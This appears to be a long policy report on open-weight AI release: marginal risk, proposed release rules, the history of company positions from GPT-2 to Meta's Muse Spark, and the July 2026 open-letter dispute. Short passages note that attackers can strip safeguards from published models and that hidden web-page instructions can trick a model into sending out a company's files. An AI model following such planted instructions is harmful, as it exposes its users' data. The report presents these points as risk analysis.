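One reply is that most releases add no risk. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. If each had raised the existing risk by 5 per cent, the total would have grown sixfold. But an attacker can use the best model available, so a release that is worse than existing models in every respect hardly matters. The problem is therefore smaller, but it remains, because three models advanced what open models could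 do in hacking between July and November 2026 alone.

Defences can also improve between releases. If each release raises the risk by 5 per cent and defenders then cut it by 5 per cent, the risk stays almost level, since 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975. Such an offset is more plausible in software, where companies can repair flaws quickly, than in biology.

Developers can add that holding back is pointless if a competitor will publish anyway. This may well be true for a single company, but it means that rules each company applies to its own models cannot control the total risk, which supports a shared limit. A better reply is that benefits accumulate too, and ten releases might help defenders and ordinary users more than they help criminals. Measuring marginal risk cannot settle whether they do, because it leaves out most of the benefits.

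The simplest remedy is to freeze the baseline at a fixed date. In the example, the second release would then fail the 5 per cent rule, because the two together add 10.25 per cent. But a frozen baseline would eventually block models that add nothing to what anyone can already download, and the public would lose their benefits for no gain in safety. A fixed limit on absolute risk has the same drawback once a developer has ignored it. A more flexible approach is to keep the moving baseline but regularly check how far the total has risen. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends such reviews but does not say how large a total would be too much.

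### Release rules under discussion in 2026

Several groups have proposed rules for turning such estimates into a decision. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, proposed tiered release, in which the most dangerous models face the strictest conditions, and Özcan and colleagues repeated the proposal in 2026. Thinking Machines proposes staged release, in which a developer widens access to a model step by step. Tse and colleagues, of the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI and GLM-5.3's developer Z.ai, sort models into green, yellow and red zones and recommend heavier testing the closer a model comes to the best closed models. Zhang (2026), in the Tsinghua University master's project *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, wants developers to describe the likely attackers before testing begins.

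| Proposal | Who decides | On what test | What happens to a model that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiered release (Özcan and colleagues) | The developer, using limits that government safety institutes help to set | Tests against specific threats, such as making a pathogen | Only approved researchers may download it, or people use it on a host's computers without receiving the weights |
| Staged release (Thinking Machines) | The developer | Safety tests and the readiness of defenders, with no fixed criteria yet | It stays at a stage where the developer can monitor use and withdraw access |
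| Three zones (Tse and colleagues) | The developer | An overall judgement of whether the danger exceeds what society can absorb | Restricted or staged release in the yellow zone, no release in the red zone |
| Scaled evaluation (Tse and colleagues) | The developer | Closeness to the best closed models | The rule sets only the amount of testing, up to an outside audit |
| Attacker profiles (Zhang) | Whoever designs the tests | None of its own | The proposal leaves this open |

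Only tiered release gives anyone outside the company a large part in setting the limits. However, a researcher who has permission to download a model can pass the files on, and Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's first LLaMA model, from 2023, as evidence that such restrictions are hard to enforce. Keeping the weights on a host's computers prevents this, but researchers are then using something close to a closed model. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

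Staged release is meant to keep more of the benefits of openness. Thinking Machines suggests starting with monitored access for a limited group, including people who defend computer systems, then letting customers fine-tune the model on the developer's computers, and publishing the weights only if the evidence supports it. Hosted fine-tuning gives customers much of what they want from an open model, while the developer can still ban someone who misuses it. Thinking Machines sells such a service, Tinker, so it has a commercial reason to recommend this stage. It admits that it has not yet decided what evidence should move a model from one stage to the next. Without set criteria, a company under pressure from competitors could move through the stages as quickly as it liked.

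The consequences of each of the three zones are more definite, but the test for assigning a model to one is loose. Tse and colleagues consider where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do after an expert has modified it, and how well society can withstand the harm. They give no formula for combining these factors, so two developers could put the same model in different zones. They argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because its developer cannot monitor it or take it back.

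Scaled evaluation would spare small developers the cost of testing harmless models, but closeness to the best closed models is a poor measure of danger when those models are improving quickly. In July 2026, GLM-5.2 got less than half as far as the best American models on AISI's simulated network. Its developer could have called it well below the frontier and tested it lightly. At the start of the year, a model with the same abilities would have been close to the frontier and would have needed much more testing. The danger from those abilities would have fallen over those months only if defenders had used the better closed models to protect themselves.

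Developers also often leave the attacker vague, a weakness that Zhang's profiles address. A profile covers the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Zhang compares it to the plan that medical researchers publish before a clinical trial. If a developer has to commit to a profile in advance, it cannot look at the results and then choose an attacker against whom its model seems safe. OpenAI did much of this for gpt-oss when it specified the attacker's budget and expertise.

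Attacker profiles can mislead if testers assume each attacker works alone. As Tse and colleagues point out, a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the altered version, which amateurs can then download. A test based on an amateur should therefore use a model without refusals.

All of these rules depend on tests that are better at finding danger than at ruling it out. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". A rule that requires proof of safety before release would therefore block almost every capable model. If models were blocked only when proven dangerous, those whose dangers the tests had missed would still be released.

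Some developers voluntarily follow parts of these proposals. Z.ai let selected security partners test GLM-5.3 first, then opened access through its own service, and published the weights last. Tse and colleagues present this as an example of staged release, although their framework came out three months later, so it did not guide the decision. The two-week delay before Z.ai published the weights gave defenders little time to prepare.

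No government has made any of the proposals a condition for publishing weights. According to Zhang, public bodies in Britain and the United States have acknowledged that restricting open release is among the strongest safeguards, but have no clear procedure for deciding when to do so. Tse and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that nobody had yet defined risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models. Even basic testing is uncommon. Of the 37 model families that Paskov and colleagues reviewed, one met all four of the evaluation standards they propose for open-weight models, and most met none.

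## How did company positions develop before July 2026?

Governments have mostly let developers decide whether to publish their models' weights, and several of the largest companies have reversed their policy at least once. They usually cited safety or the public good. Most reversals also suited the company's business at the time, so it is rarely possible to tell from its statements alone why it changed its policy.

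### OpenAI from GPT-2 to GPT-4

OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory that encouraged its researchers to publish. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a version with 117 million. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) says OpenAI withheld the full model because people might use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online or automate spam. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the full model.

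Over the next nine months OpenAI published larger versions one at a time, which it called staged release. Its reasoning was an early form of what researchers now call marginal risk. In May it released a version with 345 million parameters, partly because many other groups could already train something as good. It released the full model in November. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people had given that model's writing a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next largest version, a difference OpenAI considered small. Another group of partners had fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies, but OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". OpenAI's finding is weak evidence that staged release works, since GPT-2 may have been too incoherent to be worth misusing.

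When OpenAI withheld GPT-2, it had no product to protect. It set up a profit-making arm the following month, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that summer. In 2020 OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, a much more capable model, through a programming interface, and did not release the weights. It gave three main reasons, one of which was that the income would pay for its research. Another, which it later quoted in a comment to the US government, was that it could respond to misuse, whereas nobody can adjust access to a published model that turns out to be harmful. Both reasons supported the same decision, so outsiders could not tell how much each one mattered.

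By March 2023 ChatGPT was a worldwide success, and OpenAI became even more secretive. It withheld even the model's size, training data and methods from the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), citing both competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told Fortune (2023) that competition was the main reason. A month later, he said in Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023) that open models keep power from concentrating in the hands of the people who build AI. He also said that publishing powerful future models would be irresponsible, but that current models were not that capable. His remarks suggest that OpenAI was hiding GPT-4's design from rivals and expected safety to become the stronger reason later.

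Three of the people who announced GPT-2, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, helped found Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic has never published the weights of a Claude model, so it is the only large American developer whose policy has hardly changed.

### LLaMA and the senators' letter

Meta adopted the researchers' argument for access in February 2023, when it released LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion parameters. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) argued that researchers could not work on bias, toxicity and false statements in language models because so few of them had full access to such a model. Meta offered the weights to approved researchers under a non-commercial licence, "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse". It gave up very little revenue by doing so, because it made its money from advertising and had no rival to ChatGPT.

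The restriction lasted about a week. Someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan, and users copied them to GitHub and Hugging Face while Meta filed takedown requests, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. One user got the largest model running on a single Nvidia processor, and Simon Willison ran a smaller one on a MacBook.

In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the leak (U.S. Senate, 2023). They granted that access to a full model allows research that closed systems do not, and that open models could stop a few companies from dominating AI. But they called the leak predictable, said Meta appeared to have done no meaningful risk assessment, and asked why it had not offered researchers access through an interface or on Meta's own computers. They also noted that Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun,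 had described open models as key to the company's commercial success.

The senators reported, as evidence of weak safeguards, that LLaMA would write a note pretending to be from someone's son who needed money, while ChatGPT refused. That comparison was slightly unfair, because LLaMA was a raw model for researchers and ChatGPT was a finished product. Their complaint about the missing risk assessment was stronger, since Meta had sent the model's complete files to many people and could not get them back.

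Meta responded to the letter six weeks later by going further and publishing Llama 2, which most companies could use commercially. In a memo that became public in May 2023, a Google engineer had already argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage over open models, and that Meta was the clear winner from the leak because thousands of outsiders were improving its design for free.

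### The campaigns of late 2023

Until the autumn of 2023, each company had mostly defended its own releases. Then, as governments prepared for the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England, supporters of openness began to campaign together. Mozilla published a joint statement on the eve of the summit. Its signatories, who included LeCun and a co-founder of Hugging Face, accepted that people could misuse open models but said the same was true of closed ones. They argued that public scrutiny makes technology safer and that hasty regulation could concentrate power in a few companies.

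In December, IBM and Meta founded the AI Alliance with more than 50 other organisations, among them AMD, Intel, Hugging Face and several universities. Its stated aims included shared safety tests, open models in more languages and advocacy for open development. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft were not founding members.

The two campaigns made much the same case, but their members had different interests. Many of Mozilla's signatories were academics who would lose access to models if regulators restricted publication. IBM sold consulting and software for running other people's models, and AMD and Intel sold processors that competed with Nvidia's, so all three would profit if many companies ran their own AI instead of renting it from one or two suppliers. The argument about scrutiny may still be right, but because members had such interests, the length of the Alliance's membership list is weak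 evidence for it.

### Zuckerberg in 2024 and 2025

Zuckerberg gave the fullest corporate defence of open models in his July 2024 essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He published it with Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters and came close to the best closed models of the time. He compared Llama to Linux, which had overtaken the closed versions of Unix because many people could adapt it. He defended the safety of open models on the grounds that outsiders can examine them, and that large institutions with more computing power can hold off smaller attackers who have the same model. He also argued that closing American models would not keep them from China, because spies could steal the weights anyway.

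Zuckerberg was also unusually frank about Meta's interests. Apple's control of the iPhone had limited what Meta could build, so he did not want to depend on a competitor's AI. Meta had previously published its server designs and saved billions of dollars when suppliers standardised on them. Because Meta did not sell access to models, he said, releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue, sustainability, or ability to invest in research" (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*).

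Mark Zuckerberg was more guarded about open release in July 2025 than he had been a year earlier. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, dated 30 July 2025, he wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would "raise novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan points out that Zuckerberg had already said on a podcast in 2024 that a large enough change in AI's abilities might make publication unsafe. So the essay did not contradict his earlier position, although its emphasis was very different.

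Meta's circumstances had changed as well. It released Llama 4 in April 2025, and users judged it a failure. In June Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new laboratory. Meta also offered some researchers pay packages reportedly worth hundreds of millions of dollars (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*). Spending that much gives a company more reason to keep the results to itself.

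### DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss

While Meta was becoming more cautious about open release, OpenAI was becoming less so. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model nearly as good at reasoning as OpenAI's best product, under a licence that let anyone use it. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had explained his policy to the Chinese outlet 36Kr the previous summer, saying that keeping a model closed gives only a brief advantage, that the company loses little by publishing, and that talented engineers are proud when others build on their work. DeepSeek belonged to a hedge fund and did not need to make money from its models straight away.

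Eleven days after R1 came out, a Reddit user asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about releasing weights. Altman replied that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy, but that not everyone at the company agreed and it was "not our current highest priority" (Willison, 2025). In the same session, he predicted that OpenAI would keep "less of a lead" than in previous years, according to Thurrott's *Sam Altman Discusses DeepSeek and its Impact on OpenAI*.

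Industry insiders told Fortune (2025) that DeepSeek only partly explained OpenAI's decision to release an open model. Business customers wanted models they could inspect and adapt, and OpenAI found a completely closed policy harder to justify as its competitors caught up. In July, Altman postponed the promised model for more safety tests, writing that weights cannot be pulled back once they are out. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August after testing how dangerous it could become. The company said the models would help developers who needed to run AI on their own machines and countries that could not afford closed models. It also said the world should be able to build on AI made in the United States.

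Two days later OpenAI launched GPT-5, a closed model that was better than gpt-oss. Altman's change of position therefore cost the company little, since customers still had to pay for the best model. Those who insisted on running their own model could now use gpt-oss instead of DeepSeek or Qwen, and OpenAI hoped to sell them other products.

### Other developers of open models by mid-2026

Google had adopted a similar approach earlier. Since February 2024 it has published small models called Gemma, many of which run on a laptop or a single processor, while keeping its larger Gemini models closed.

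The French company Mistral changed its approach to open release twice. It made its name in 2023 by posting a bare download link to its first model. In February 2024 it kept its best model, Mistral Large, closed and began selling it through Microsoft. In December 2025, when Chinese open models were well ahead of its own, Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 3 under a permissive licence. Its income comes largely from European companies and governments that want a supplier outside the United States and China, and many of them want to host the model themselves.

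Nvidia publishes its Nemotron models with much of their training data and methods. This creates demand for its processors and makes it less dependent on its largest customers. Google, Amazon and OpenAI are developing their own chips, so Nvidia would be in a weaker position if a few such companies ran all the world's AI. The thousands of smaller businesses that run open models have to buy their processors.

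DeepSeek's success also created an opportunity for new American companies. Reflection AI raised $2 billion in October 2025, partly from Nvidia, to build open models that could compete with Chinese ones. It planned to publish weights but keep most of its data and training methods private, and to earn money from large companies and governments. Arcee AI, a much smaller firm that had previously adapted other developers' models for business customers, published a model with 400 billion parameters in January 2026. Both were selling an American alternative to Qwen and DeepSeek, the value of which depends on customers worrying about where a model comes from.

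### Why companies give models away

Most of these decisions follow from what else the company sells. Economists call two products complements if a fall in the price of one increases demand for the other, as with printers and ink. Models are complements to processors and hosting, so Nvidia and the cloud companies gain when good models are free. Meta gains less directly. Better AI makes its apps more attractive and its advertising more effective, and the company saves money if outsiders improve the tools it uses.

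A company may also want developers to get used to its tools, or it may be trying to catch up. A company that is behind has few paying customers to lose, and a free model can win it attention and staff while forcing the leaders to cut their prices. Put together, publishing makes commercial sense when

S + D > L + H

Here S is the extra profit on the company's other products, and D is the value of outside developers' work and goodwill. L is the profit it loses because people no longer pay for access to the model, and H is the harm it suffers when rivals learn from the release.

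For Meta in 2024, L was close to zero. For OpenAI, L would have been very large if the company had published GPT-4, but it was small for gpt-oss, which was weaker than the models OpenAI sold. This explains why companies that make their money by selling models publish only their weaker ones. It also predicts that a company will become less open as it catches up, because L and H grow as its models improve. Mistral fits that prediction, since it closed its best model in 2024 and became more open again after it had fallen behind. None of the four quantities is easy to measure, though.

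### Muse Spark

Meta's Muse Spark, the first model from Wang's laboratory, fits this explanation badly. Meta released it in April 2026 without publishing the weights, although it had all the usual reasons to publish them. The company was still catching up. By its own figures, Muse Spark scored 89.5 per cent on a test of doctoral-level science questions, against 92.7 to 94.3 per cent for the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta also still relied on advertising for its income, and after Llama 4 it badly needed developers to return.

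Wang later gave safety as the reason. He told Bloomberg that the model had "triggered some high risk areas" early in training, particularly in biology, according to TelecomLive's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy*. Meta's own testing gives this some support. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) covers a version of the model that spends longer on hard problems. Meta could not rule out a high risk that, without safeguards, this version would help with chemical or biological weapons. With safeguards, it rated the risk "moderate or lower". The safeguards were trained refusals, monitoring of users over time and measures against persistent misuse, and most of this protection would be lost if Meta published the model.

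The same tests suggest how much a release might have added to what was already openly available. On a test of practical virology, Muse Spark scored 49.7 per cent and the version that thinks for longer scored 51.9. Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta had published a year before, scored 26.1, and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 scored 41.6. Muse Spark was therefore far ahead of Meta's last open model but only about eight points ahead of Kimi K2.5, which anybody could already download. Meta said it did not test what an attacker could achieve by fine-tuning Muse Spark because users did not have the weights, so the results do not show how dangerous an open release would have been.

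Biological risk also doesn't explain everything Meta did. Refusals and monitoring work well when a company sells access through an interface, but Meta offered such access only to selected partners. Kahn calls the model "even more proprietary" than its rivals' paid ones. Meta may have been short of computing power, or wary of another embarrassing launch. It may also have wanted to keep its most expensive work for an assistant that it was about to put into WhatsApp, Instagram and its glasses. In the formula, H had grown, because competitors could have built on research that had cost Meta billions. Meta had both safety and business reasons to keep the weights private, as OpenAI had in 2020.

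Meta never gave up on openness entirely. On the day Muse Spark came out, Zuckerberg said the Muse family would include new open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). In August Meta released the first of them, Muse Glimmer, which is distilled from Muse Spark and small enough for a laptop. In an essay published the same day, Zuckerberg again warned against leaving advanced AI to a few companies, though he told an interviewer around that time, "It's not that everything we do is open source either", as quoted in The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*.

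Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agreed with him about the importance of open models. But Lane told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, 2026) that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's systems, even fully open ones. People who run a free model would benefit too, but Lane is right that a single dominant supplier would defeat much of the purpose of open models.

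Meta also intends to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*. If Meta kept the first Muse Spark closed because of the danger in biology, it would have to explain why a later version is safe to publish. It might have filtered the dangerous material out of the training data. It could also argue that other companies' open models had improved so much since April that its own would add little, which is the argument OpenAI used for the middle-sized GPT-2 in May 2019.

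## What did companies argue in July 2026?

Until the summer of 2026, AI companies argued mainly about which of their own models to publish. In July, US officials discussed restricting models that Chinese companies had published, and American developers had to say whether they supported the idea. Most of the large developers signed an open letter defending open-weight models. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply.

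### From Kimi K3 to the open letter

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. Four days later, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that parts of the Trump administration were looking for ways to keep American companies from using Chinese models. They had tried in 2025, but colleagues who worried about slowing innovation stopped them. In public, the administration said it supported open models but accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable by distillation. Moonshot denied this, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* (2026).

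*Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nearly 200 startups warned the president that a ban would kill hundreds of startups and hand the market to Anthropic. On 24 July, 25 larger companies and groups, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter hosted by Microsoft. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared it in his first post on X. Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend, and by 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). On Monday 27 July, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group that develops open security tools, and Amodei published his reply that night.

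Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* observes that the letter "manages not to mention China at all". The signatories write about American leadership, which is a reason to build good American open models, but they do not say what the government should do about Chinese ones, which were the subject of the dispute. Leaving China out probably made it easier for companies with different views on China to sign.

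### The letter's case and Amodei's answers

The letter relies on six premises. In the reply that Anthropic published, Amodei accepts three of them and disputes two.

| Premise | The letter's argument | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Startups, universities and public bodies can build on advanced models without training one or paying frontier prices for every task | Agrees |
| Competition | Rivalry among developers, chip makers and cloud companies lowers prices and spreads the gains | Agrees, "at least for some use cases" |
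| Customer control | Organisations can keep their data, adapt a model to their needs and avoid depending on one supplier | Agrees |
| Equal tools for defenders | Attackers use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability | Doubts that broad access helps defenders more than attackers |
| Danger of relying on a few closed models | Closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and each one is a single point of failure | Gives no direct answer |
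| Outside inspection | Many researchers can find weaknesses and develop safeguards | Doubts that open weights make safeguards easier to develop |

The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since developers cannot control published weights or easily trace modified copies. But they say that prohibiting open weights is the wrong response. Amodei agrees, and writes that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open-weight models. In his view, stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition without stopping attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. The two sides disagree about whether openness makes the most capable models safer, and about what should happen before a developer publishes one.

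The premise about defenders supports giving them good tools, but it supports publishing those tools only if defenders can't get equally good ones another way, such as vetted access to a closed model, or if they gain more from publication than attackers do. Amodei thinks attackers are at least as likely to gain more. His example is biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while protecting a population would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop and distribute Covid-19 vaccines.

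The example is good, but it does not refute the letter, which discusses attackers and defenders only in cybersecurity. The evidence there is mixed. One open model helped Hugging Face investigate a break-in, and another turned Mozilla's published fixes into working attacks on Firefox. Amodei also attributes a stronger claim to the signatories than they made. They wrote that openness "may be one of the most important paths" to safety, and he objects to the idea that it necessarily helps. He concludes only that developers should test such questions before release instead of assuming the answer.

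In a long post on X in August, Amodei came closer to answering the premise about concentration (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). He accepted that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but said open models only partly solve this because people still need computing power to train and run them. This objection holds for training, but less so for running a model, since customers can choose among many competing hosts of the popular open models.

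### Amodei's three measures

Amodei's main worry has little to do with open weights. He fears that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. A model that China trained in secret for its army could be more dangerous than any model it published. Misuse by criminals and terrorists comes second, and here he does think open models potentially riskier, because nobody can monitor their use or withdraw them. He proposes three measures:

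- The United States should not sell advanced chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should stop smuggling. He argues that China makes too few chips to overtake American developers without them.
- It should act against large-scale distillation, which lets Chinese developers come within a few months of the best American models while using fewer chips.
- All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should undergo mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models would be exempt.

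The letter does not discuss chip exports. The two sides are fairly close on distillation. The signatories defend it as a common technique but accept that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" are a legitimate concern. Amodei endorses their call for targeted legal and commercial measures. The two sides could still disagree about which cases are unlawful.

Mandatory testing could affect open release more than any other measure. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic proposed letting the government block frontier models that fail independent safety tests, with penalties tied to a company's global revenue. Because filters and monitoring can help only closed models pass, the same test would probably stop more open models than closed ones. Amodei could reply that this reflects a real difference in risk, and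 that developers may learn to pass by removing dangerous knowledge from their models before publishing them. He is right that Anthropic has not called for a ban on open models as a category, but its proposal could still keep the most capable ones from being published. The letter's signatories do not say whether they would count such a test as one of the "premature restrictions" they oppose.

Amodei's argument against bans also applies to his own proposal. An American testing law would not stop Moonshot from publishing a model in Beijing, and attackers could still download it. He acknowledges that testing would have to be global and include China, which he thinks may be possible because China also has reason to fear biological weapons. Until testing is global, the law would mainly restrict American open models.

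### The comparison with open-source software

The letter begins with the programmers who promoted open-source software in the 1980s, when many people believed companies had to tightly control their code. Open-source software now runs most of the internet. The signatories conclude that transparency can be more secure than obscurity, and that the same may be true of AI.

Openness improves software security because anyone who notices strange behaviour can read the source code, find the lines responsible and write a correction. The maintainers review it and publish a new version, which protects everyone who installs it. In 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, investigated why some logins were taking half a second too long and found a backdoor in xz, a widely used compression tool. He could trace the cause because the code was public. But openness does not guarantee that anyone will look.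 The Heartbleed flaw stayed in OpenSSL, which much of the web used for encryption, for two years before researchers reported it in 2014.

Outsiders can also search an open model for flaws more thoroughly than a closed one. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that open systems are easier to evaluate because anyone can examine them. But nobody can read weights as a programmer reads code, and flaws are even harder to repair than to find. There is no faulty line to correct, so researchers have to fine-tune the model and test it again. Fine-tuning may affect unrelated behaviour, and no test can cover every prompt.

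The comparison between software and AI models is weakest once a fix exists. People install a software update because the flaw endangers them. But if the flaw is that a model will help build a cyberattack, the person running the model may be the attacker, who would want to keep the old version.

The comparison works much better for other flaws. For example, if hidden instructions on a web page can trick a model into sending out the files of the company using it, that company is the victim, so it will want the repaired version as soon as possible. Outside inspection can therefore make open models safer for the people who use them, even if it does little to stop people from using them to harm others.

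The signatories are right that access to weights helps researchers develop safeguards, as it did in the work on persona vectors, but Amodei is also right that a developer has more trouble keeping a safeguard in place after publishing the weights. A technique that researchers discover on an open model may therefore protect closed models best.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance

The comparison holds well for much of what Nvidia's alliance produces, because it is ordinary software. An AI agent consists of a model and a harness, the program that gives the model tools and carries out its actions. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* argues that safety depends on this whole system, including its permissions and logs, and not only on whether the weights are open. Nvidia contributed a framework for building harnesses whose behaviour is easier to test and trace. Hugging Face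 has offered the PyTorch Foundation its Safetensors format, which stores weights in files that cannot run hidden code when opened.

The alliance began with more than 35 partners, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members*, and Nvidia now lists over 100, not including OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Many of the alliance's tools would be just as useful around a closed model, so they are a good reason to share security software but a weaker reason to publish model weights. The tools also would not restrain a criminal, who can build a harness without permissions or logs.

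Nvidia also asks regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". It admits in the same announcement that people can misuse these models and weaken their safeguards. Regulators have to consider both, because the same model can help one hospital's security team and put another hospital at risk.

### OpenAI before and after it signed

Two days before the letter appeared, OpenAI took a position that both camps could have accepted. A spokesperson said in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* that open source was part of "democratizing access", but within a national framework that would let the United States evaluate new models quickly. The spokesperson also said Chinese advances were "not an argument against openness". OpenAI did not explain how the framework would treat open models.

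Some OpenAI staff were blunter. Dean Ball, the company's head of strategic futures, called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", meaning that they slow AI progress, according to Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI*. Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026) quotes an OpenAI executive warning of a "dystopian hellscape" dominated by Chinese open-source technology.

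Five people told The New York Times that OpenAI and Anthropic had raised concerns about Chinese open models with regulators, according to 凤凰网科技's *美媒：OpenAI游说美国限制中国开源模型，黄仁勋马斯克公开反对* (2026). The same report says OpenAI's allies privately pushed for limits while the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly supported open source. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he had not taken part in any conversation with the administration about banning Chinese open models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). His statement does not cover his colleagues or the company's allies.

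The letter is compatible with most of what OpenAI had said before, even though signing it looks like a reversal. It opposes only "premature" restrictions, which leaves room for a national framework. It also accepts action against unlawful distillation, and it did not oblige OpenAI to publish another model. However, the letter says that concentrating advanced AI behind a few closed models makes the risks worse, which is awkward for OpenAI because closed models are its main business.

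OpenAI also differed from Anthropic on testing. That same week, it endorsed a Massachusetts safety bill that lacked the independent tests every six months included in a version Anthropic had supported. OpenAI thus favoured lighter rules for its own models as well as opposing early restrictions on open ones.

### Self-interest and regulatory capture

Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the three best-known companies missing from the original letter, would gain most from a crackdown on open models. OpenAI and Google signed within days, which left Anthropic to face most of the suspicion. Axios reported in *Anthropic's lonely island* that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and that investors had valued it at $965 billion in May. Cheap open models threaten that valuation.

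David Sacks, a technology investor who advises the White House, had already made this accusation in October 2025, when he wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted in Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). In July 2026 he extended it to the leading closed laboratories, saying they "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". A source close to the administration told Axios that these laboratories or their allies proposed a ban on open-source models every three to five months. The source was anonymous and did not say which laboratory, so this doesn't show that Amodei's denial is false.

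Economists speak of regulatory capture when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Sacks means that a company uses fear of AI to obtain rules that it can easily follow and its competitors cannot. This can happen because compliance often costs every company about the same. Suppose testing a new model costs $10 million, an invented figure. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $65 billion in August, so one test would cost it about 0.015 per cent of a year's revenue. A company with revenue of $20 million a year would have to spend half its annual revenue on the same test.

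Amodei replies that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. According to Kahn, Amodei said that many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low training costs, or apply only to the most advanced models. Those exemptions help a startup that adapts small models, but not a company that builds an open model as good as Claude, the kind of competitor Anthropic has most reason to fear.

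Kahn finds Sacks's view of regulation too simple. San Francisco restaurants have to follow many rules, which large chains can probably afford more easily, yet the city has more than 3,000 restaurants, and food safety laws make the public better off. This shows that regulation need not destroy competition. But opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model, and losing a competitor does more harm in a field with only a few serious ones.

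The letter's supporters have interests too. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, notes that Nvidia would gain by selling chips, and the coding company Replit by paying less for the models behind its products. She suggests OpenAI may have signed because it does not want the government deciding which models companies can offer. Sacks is an investor. He and his firm say they have sold large parts of their AI holdings, but Gizmodo reports that questions about his position continue. As with the AI Alliance in 2023, the number of signatories is therefore weak evidence about safety.

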